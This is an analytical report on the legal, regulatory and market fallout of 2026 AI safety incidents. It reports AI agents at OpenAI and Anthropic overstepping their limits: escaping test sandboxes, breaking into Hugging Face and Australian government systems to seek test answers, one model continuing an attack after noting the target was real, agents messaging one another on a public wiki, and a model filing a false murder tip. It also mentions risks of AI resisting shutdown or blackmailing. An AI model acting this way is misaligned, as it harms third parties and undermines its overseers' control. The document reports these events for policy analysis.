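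Investors would have more to fear if a regulator's action against Grok spread to the rest of SpaceX. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) pointed out that the draft prospectus left unclear whether the whole company or only xAI could lose access to a market. Starlink needs permission to operate in each country, and losing it in a few large ones could cost more than every fine in the table. But a government would need legal grounds to punish a satellite service for a chatbot's images, and doing so would cut off customers who had nothing to do with the images.

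## OpenAI and Anthropic: AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before releasing agents, developers test how well they can hack. By early December the FTC had demanded documents and testimony, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations, but neither regulator had fined either company. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own reports, so regulators have to decide how severely to punish a company for an incident it reported itself.

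### What the companies had said about containment

OpenAI (2026) said its tests of hacking skills ran in a "highly isolated environment" with tightly limited network access. It made this claim on 21 July, in the post that announced its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody who read the whole post would have thought the isolation had worked. The same words in a sales document a month earlier would have been a bigger problem, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the isolation fail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, gives these dates:

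- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- 5 July: after a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised system offline.
- 7 July: the hacking tests resumed.
- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.

The monitoring tools raised alerts, but the staff on call underestimated the first one. OpenAI concedes that some of these alerts could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize how significant the agents' activity was. Their lack of awareness could help OpenAI defend against a fraud claim, but not against an FTC claim.

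In April, Anthropic described how it monitored its internal coding agents by reviewing records of their work afterwards. The same month, it reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a restricted environment in a test that instructed it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", in its containment and monitoring work. It had largely relied on a single layer of defence for these, and it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records.

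Anthropic's statements about monitoring its coding agents may well have been true, but a reader could easily have assumed that the company also monitored the agents it asked to hack. The FTC can treat an omission like this as deceptive.

### What happened and who found it

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Not disclosed | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September |
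| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics | June | Mid-August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic and the police, 9 October |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had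 no malicious intent, according to The Record.

Over the following weeks, the technology chief of Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of the company's customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's seven-bullet update of 28 July with Hugging Face's detailed report.

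OpenAI also said in that update that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In mid-August it discovered that one of its models had broken into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran commands and took internal files and credentials, but no patient records. Agents had also accessed three other Australian agencies' sites, with less serious results. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September through a general email address. The prime minister told the public two weeks later, before OpenAI had done so. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised and said it waited because it wanted to give a full account.

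OpenAI's agents had posted messages to one another on the German wiki for months before outside researchers noticed, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI reportedly declined to disclose the episode (Semafor, *OpenAI implicated in another hack*, 2026). Researchers then found that agents had reached at least 12 more sites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes this later activity as closer to spam than to hacking.

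OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The runs affected three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, its code ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

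On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model went beyond its task but did not escape the test environment.

The Philadelphia case did little damage but was embarrassing. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on random websites, and the model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times). *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the company disclosed the tip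 along with other cases, including one in which a model submitted forms to a government website.

### Who is responsible for an agent

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, argued on 25 September that developers are responsible for their agents. According to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he objected to talk of agents that "break loose" and said that nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. He also suggested that the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches could apply to AI developers.

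His argument fits the three July incidents at Anthropic fairly well. The company had told Claude to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of information, set no limits on where to look, and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic said at first that this was closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That explanation may reassure people who worry about rogue AI, but it also places the blame on people at Anthropic and its contractor. By 31 August, Anthropic had concluded that alignment was part of the problem too, because one of its models had continued an attack after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the target was real.

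The argument applies less well to the Australian breach, because OpenAI had asked for research on government spending on skin medicines and had not told the model to hack anything. OpenAI could still be negligent for running an experimental model without its full safeguards. That case would depend on what precautions a careful developer takes, and the industry has not agreed on those precautions.

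Criminal charges look unlikely. The main US hacking law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this difficulty with senators. Pennsylvania's law against false reports similarly applies only to a person who knows the information is false. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to enforce section 5, which helps explain why it has become the main federal agency pursuing these incidents.

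### What the FTC's demands can lead to

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies in mid-October, the same week eight states sued OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation had begun in the summer. Each demand was about 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy and promotional material, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Later that month, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives and from people at other AI companies.

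The FTC also planned to question researchers at METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked to assess the incidents, according to The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*. METR could help the FTC compare what the companies knew with what they published. But developers may give outside evaluators less access if what the evaluators learn could reach the FTC.

A civil investigative demand is not an accusation. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. Once it has the documents, the FTC can:

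- close the investigation, often without publishing what it found
- negotiate an order that restricts future claims or requires better safeguards
- issue a complaint or sue
- share the evidence with other law enforcement agencies, such as state attorneys general, on condition that they keep it confidential

It cannot send anyone to prison or, in most cases, fine a company for a first breach. A similar demand sent to OpenAI in 2023 asked for all the company's public statements about its products' accuracy, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. That demand apparently never led to a complaint.

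The National Law Review describes two theories the FTC could use. One is that failing to contain an agent is unfair. The agency would have to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided being a target, but the known damage to consumers is small, and Ferguson insisted on proof of substantial injury when he opposed the Rytr order.

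Deception may be easier to prove, partly because the companies made new safety claims when they explained the incidents. OpenAI says the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found in July. Both are factual claims that business customers have good reason to care about. The FTC's substantiation rule requires the companies to have had evidence for these claims before making them.

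Anthropic should be able to produce that evidence easily by running the records of its six harmful runs through its commercial safeguards and counting how many they block. If it did this before publishing the claim, the documents should show it. If it only assumed the result, the FTC could have a case even if the safeguards work. Six runs would be too few to support a general claim that the safeguards block hacking, but Anthropic's claim was only about those runs.

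### Europe and the research exemption

Both companies told the European Commission about the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October the Commission had sent both questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

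The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during research. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

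The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world one when an agent breaks into a real company. The developers could answer that the phrase means trials deliberately run outside the laboratory, and that they were trying to keep their agents inside it. The Commission could avoid this dispute by treating the breaches as evidence that a company had assessed its risks badly, a view that Bloomberg's sources also mention. That argument would be strongest for models already on sale in Europe.

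A second difficulty is that the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach and after OpenAI's agents had begun using the German wiki. Its case would be simpler if either company gave it incomplete or misleading answers in October, since that would be a new offence.

### A White House pledge and a suit to stop development

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the agreement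 "morally binding". It has no legal force and sets no penalties, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*.

The pledge could still create legal risk for the companies. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments, presumably by treating a broken public promise as deception. It is easy to check whether a company hired an outside auditor as promised. But if a company promised that its models would not hack anyone, which is much harder to ensure, the FTC would have to decide whether customers took that as a guarantee or an aim. Anthropic found the false Philadelphia tip the day before its chief executive signed the pledge, but did not tell the police until the following week.

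On 12 November, four nonprofits sued to halt frontier development, which is far more than the FTC or the Commission has sought. Their case will be difficult because US courts usually require plaintiffs to show that the defendant has injured them or is about to. An organisation that no agent has hacked would have to rely mainly on future danger. Even a judge who accepted that the incidents were serious could choose a narrower remedy, such as a ban on particular tests until someone has checked the containment.

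### Why the backers' share prices reveal little

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July, so the closest available test is whether their listed backers lost value, net of the market, when the incidents became public. This test can detect only enormous losses. A fall is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise unless it exceeds about two standard deviations of the backer's daily abnormal return. The smallest loss in the developer's value that would stand out is therefore

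2 × daily standard deviation × backer's market value ÷ backer's stake

The figures below are illustrative, except for Microsoft's stake, which is the one it held after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

| Backer | Stake | Market value | Daily standard deviation | Smallest detectable loss at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI | $3 trillion | 1.5% | $333 billion |
| SoftBank | 11% of OpenAI | $150 billion | 3% | $82 billion |
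| Amazon | 15% of Anthropic | $2.5 trillion | 1.5% | $500 billion |
| Alphabet | 14% of Anthropic | $4 trillion | 1.5% | $857 billion |

The UK study's average would imply a $22 billion loss for OpenAI, which would be too small to detect even in SoftBank's shares, the most sensitive test in the table. The timing makes any effect harder to isolate, because Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet usually report quarterly results in the second half of July, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their main disclosures. Hugging Face had also announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so some investors may already have suspected a leading developer.

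There is also little reason to expect a large loss, because most of the victims were not customers. Business customers might worry that an agent would damage their systems, but the companies could reply that customers get models with more safeguards.

The most visible consequences are ones the companies accepted themselves. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI introduced controls that it said would slow its research. OpenAI also promised money for Australia's cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Insurers have begun to redraft their cyber policies.

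### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

Punishing companies for incidents they report could lead them to conceal incidents instead. Suppose a developer discovers a breach that nobody else has noticed, outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, and the penalty for a concealed breach is $500 million. Concealment then has an expected cost of $100 million. A developer that thinks only about money will report the breach if the penalty for a reported breach is less than $100 million, a fifth of the penalty for a concealed one. If regulators impose $500 million either way, it will conceal the breach.

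Leniency does not solve the problem of companies that never look for incidents. Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 runs to find its three, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to report or conceal. Regulators would also need to penalise companies for failing to monitor, or require developers to carry out such searches.

The usual reply to the objection is that regulators can punish the false claim or the delay without punishing the report. The Justice Department did something similar with Cruise, charging it over a false record while giving it credit for investigating itself. Leniency for voluntary disclosure would also not apply to several of the 2026 incidents, which the developers did not effectively report themselves. Hugging Face announced the July breach, the prime minister announced the Australian one, and outside researchers found the messages on the wiki.

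An FTC spokesman said in October that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and that doing so was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). He did not cite a law, and immediate disclosure conflicts with OpenAI's wish to investigate first. A sensible compromise is to warn the victim within days and publish the full account later. Anthropic contacted its victims three days after finding the July incidents, whereas OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia.

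The reply is persuasive in principle, but regulators have not clearly followed it. The EU's technology commissioner mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, yet the Commission sent its information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published long reports about their own failures. Those two companies also had the most serious known breaches, so the reports may not be why they received the requests.

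The investigations have not stopped Anthropic from disclosing incidents so far. It published the Philadelphia case and several others on 9 October, after news of the FTC's investigation came out. This is only weak evidence that investigations do not discourage disclosure, because Anthropic had already told the police and the other agencies involved, and any of them could have made the incidents public.

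## Anthropic: a share sale after safety problems were disclosed

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. Thirteen days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had reported that Anthropic's latest risk report understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. The shares fell below $83 within a week but closed at $126 on 4 December. Tesla and SpaceX have large businesses besides AI, whereas Anthropic sells little except AI models and markets itself as the safety-focused developer. Its share price is therefore the best test so far of whether investors penalise a weak safety claim. The test is seriously flawed, though, because faster AI development may please shareholders even if it worries people who study AI risk.

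### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the company also emphasizes safety to attract business customers. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses in the prospectus of the term "Company Purpose", which means the development of AI for humanity's benefit.

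Most of this is puffery, but one promise was specific. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

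In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months. Big advances in capability also need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi calls this a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time, and says the company broke promises that people had relied on.

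A court would be unlikely to treat the change as fraud, because Anthropic announced it openly and nothing suggests the original promise was insincere. Private investors did not visibly object. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company raised money at a $380 billion valuation in the month it dropped the pledge and at $965 billion in late May, but does not claim a causal link between the dropped pledge and the fundraising.

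Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics by listing safety decisions that cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

### How far the August report was wrong

Without the pledge, outsiders depend more on the risk reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. It said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

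METR then spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data from Anthropic and held around 15 interviews with key staff. It published two reports on 5 November. In one, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration.

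In the other, METR compared public and private versions of the August report with internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic's and METR's numbers conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August figure was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's was about how fast models improve, whatever the cause. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.5 times, which is less than double. So the sentence in the August report may have been true even if the report as a whole gave too mild an impression, and investors would struggle to prove fraud on those facts.

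METR also had doubts about its own estimate. The acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent progress look faster than it was.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Investors now had to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's account of its own research.

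Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement, in which he also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy. He did not address the criticism of the August report.

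METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This distinction helps Anthropic because a company can change its forecast without admitting that it misdescribed its situation three months earlier.

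Investors had some notice before November that outsiders were asking for corrections. METR (2026) had reviewed the part of the February risk report on the dangers of automated research, and said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. Anthropic's warnings include these:

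- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.
- Models could improve too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, and models that help to build their successors could pass on hidden flaws.
- AI systems could resist being shut down, resort to blackmail or break into other organisations' computers.
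- People harmed by its models could sue. The law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions remains unsettled.
- No single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had predicted in September that ending civilisation would be "a doozy of a risk factor".

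thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had been much blunter in September. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The State of AI. An investor could argue that the prospectus should have been equally blunt. But Hubinger had made his views public two months before the sale, so Anthropic could reply that buyers already knew them.

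### How warnings protect a company

A warning makes a fraud suit harder to win. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts read a forecast together with the warnings around it, so a specific warning can keep a hopeful forecast from being misleading. A company that describes a danger also seems less likely to have been hiding it, which weakens the case for scienter, as it did for Tesla. Investors may also struggle to show loss causation, because the price they paid may already have reflected the risk.

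A 1995 US law protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. For its prospectus, Anthropic therefore has to rely on the courts' doctrine, which protects forecasts but not statements about the past or present.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook on this theory in 2023, over its warnings about the misuse of users' data, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question. An AI developer that wrote only that its agents "could" break into other companies' computers would risk a similar lawsuit if they already had. Anthropic was prudent to cite its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*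 (2026) reports it did.

The timing also protects Anthropic. Its shares first became available on an exchange two weeks after METR criticised the August report and nine days after the company said it met its threshold. A buyer who complains that the August report was misleading will have to explain why the correction was not enough.

Investors suing over the prospectus would most naturally use section 11, which does not require scienter, but it limits damages by measuring losses from no more than the offer price. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened and sold at $76 on 24 November lost $35.50 a share but could recover at most $7. Anyone who still holds the shares at $126 has no section 11 damages.

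Buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That may be hard for people who bought Anthropic shares on the exchange, because many employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and any shares they sold would be mixed with those from the offering.

### From $83 to $126

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on the same day it said it had met the threshold. Orders far exceeded the supply, so it raised the price to $83 and the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal. The new price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others had rights to acquire. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total, counting the banks' option to sell extra shares and a private sale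 to companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Date | Share price | News around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Anthropic prices the offering |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day of trading; US indexes hit seven-month lows |
| 20 November | $88.91 | Global sell-off; Apple's plans for an AI agent |
| 24 November | Below $83 | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models |
| 25 November | $82.79 | Lowest price so far, $73.85, during the day |
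| 27 November | $91.88 | |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Anthropic delays its next model; MSCI indexes add the shares |
| 4 December | $126.00 | OpenAI reportedly misses revenue targets |

Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) gives the first-day price. Anthropic's shares rose that day while the wider market fell (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next day they dropped to within five cents of the offer price (The Wall Street Journal, *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*, 2026) before closing 8.5% down.

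Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, but worries about AI spending then pulled down many AI shares, so the offer price is not clear evidence of a safety discount. The increase from $78 to $83 also does not show that investors were unconcerned by METR's finding, because Anthropic set the range after METR's reports came out. An event study of the finding is impossible because there was no public share price on 5 November.

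### What a single day can show

The fall on 24 November looks like a better test. By midday the shares had dropped to $76, almost 12% below the previous close, on the day Axios reported the staff's fears about unreleased models. But Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear, and there were plenty of other candidates:

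- The analyst Dan Ives thought investors were moving money into riskier positions elsewhere.
- Nvidia was down more than 7% by midday, having gained over 30% the day before. However, CNBC reported that most big AI shares rose, so a general fall in the sector explains little.
- Traders had bought and sold almost 500,000 options by noon, about 300,000 of them puts, which gain value when a share price falls. Dealers who sell puts often protect themselves by selling the shares.
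- Early buyers may have been taking profits, and some staff were free to sell.

Anthropic had also traded for only three days, too short a time to estimate a beta, but options prices give a rough idea of the daily noise. They implied a yearly volatility of 96%. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation of about 6%. A 12% fall would then be about two standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The UK study's average loss of 2.62%, or about $30 billion for Anthropic, would be less than half a standard deviation.

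That estimate of the noise may be too high, because the fall itself pushed up the price of options. If the true daily figure were 4%, the fall would be three standard deviations, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. Investors still would not know which piece of news was responsible. Minute-by-minute prices could show whether the shares began to fall before or after Axios published its story.

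Two trading days later, on 27 November, the shares closed above their level before the fall. If the staff's fears had convinced investors that the company was permanently worth less, good news must have offset the loss quickly.

The same caution applies to the jump of nearly 16% on 30 November. Amodei announced that day that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

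*Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But an analyst had forecast strong sales growth, and MSCI had added the shares to its indexes, which many funds copy. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) classed the delay as neutral news and the forecast and index entry as positive. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors reward caution. At most it suggests that they didn't expect a six-week delay to hurt Anthropic much, even though the leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

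The shares rose a further 8% on 3 December, after Anthropic published research on AI's progress in attacking the mathematics behind encryption and the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to new standards. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* listed the research as good news because it might attract businesses and governments as customers, although a security official would see a model that weakens encryption as a danger.

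On 4 December the shares closed at a record $126, 52% above the offer price, valuing Anthropic at about $1.66 trillion. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each fell about 8% that day. The price may come under pressure on 15 December, when existing holders can sell up to 303 million more shares, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026).

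### Who can discipline Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders can vote against its directors if they are unhappy with its safety record, but they do not have enough votes to win. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) gave governance the widest range of possible scores in its assessment of the company, partly because nobody knew whether the founders would have control.

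The Trust can choose most of Anthropic's board, but thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its power will grow if enough founders leave, but for now the people best placed to enforce Anthropic's safety claims are largely the ones who made them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose. This protects the founders if they choose safety over profit, because a shareholder who sues over a six-week delay will probably lose. It does much less to make them choose safety. Under Delaware law, anyone with $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce the balance, but a court will normally accept an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made. Members of the public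 harmed by an AI system cannot sue under this rule.

Selling the shares pressures the company only when it needs money or pays people in shares. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and private sale raised about $118 billion more before fees. Together, these would cover the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year more than three times over. But its commitments total about $895 billion, so it may need investors again if sales disappoint. A low share price would also make it harder to keep employees.

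Customers may have more influence. Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few of them, including Microsoft and SpaceX, and losing a single large customer over a safety failure would hurt it immediately. But customers' interests are narrower than the public's. A business that uses Claude to write software has good reason to care whether an agent will damage its systems, but little reason to care whether Anthropic's research is speeding up by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

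### Ignored, priced in or outweighed

Anthropic's private valuation more than doubled in the months after it dropped its pledge, which supports the view that investors ignore safety claims. Ignoring the risk of extinction may even be rational, because selling Anthropic's shares would not protect an investor from a catastrophe that destroyed every other investment too. This reasoning does not apply to smaller failures, such as an agent damaging a customer's systems or a regulator blocking a model, which would cost Anthropic money but leave the rest of the market intact.

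Another possibility is that the price already reflected the bad news. By the time the shares went on sale, Anthropic had disclosed its agents' break-ins, the FTC had demanded its executives' testimony, and METR had published its criticism. The acceleration was not completely new either. According to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a new model's documentation weeks before METR's report. But thezvi also notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so ordinary investors are unlikely to have fully anticipated it.

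Growth is probably the most important part of the explanation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 billion a year later. Its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and in thezvi's account of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. METR's finding therefore showed investors that the plan they were paying for was working faster than Anthropic had said, whereas most corrective disclosures show that a company is worse at something than it claimed.

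Suppose the finding led investors to expect 6% more profit from faster progress and 2% less because regulators might step in. The shares would be worth 4% more, even though investors had taken the danger into account. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, the 2% reduction would be $22 billion, but nobody could detect it from the share price alone.

Analysts' disagreement about growth could easily hide a larger discount for safety problems. In the weeks after the listing, HSBC set a target price of $90 and Arete Research set one of $300. A clearer test would need bad news about safety that isn't also good news about capability, such as proof that the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial models had never worked as the company described.

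## Insurers: exclusions, small limits and cancelled policies

Investors could buy Anthropic's shares without valuing its safety claims, but an insurer has to price a risk before covering it. Most insurers have avoided pricing the risks of AI developers. Some exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, and many others have obtained the option to do so. Munich Re's specialist AI policy covers at most $50 million, about 3% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books. Insurers can also punish a false claim directly by cancelling the policy of a buyer that misdescribed its controls. The clearest example, from 2022, concerned a manufacturer's login security.

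### Frequency, severity and independence

An underwriter, who decides what an insurer will cover and at what price, starts by estimating how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI chatbots, and each has a 1% chance a year of a mistake that costs $1 million. The expected annual cost is $10,000 per business, or $100 million in total. After adding expenses and a profit margin, the insurer might charge each business $13,000 a year.

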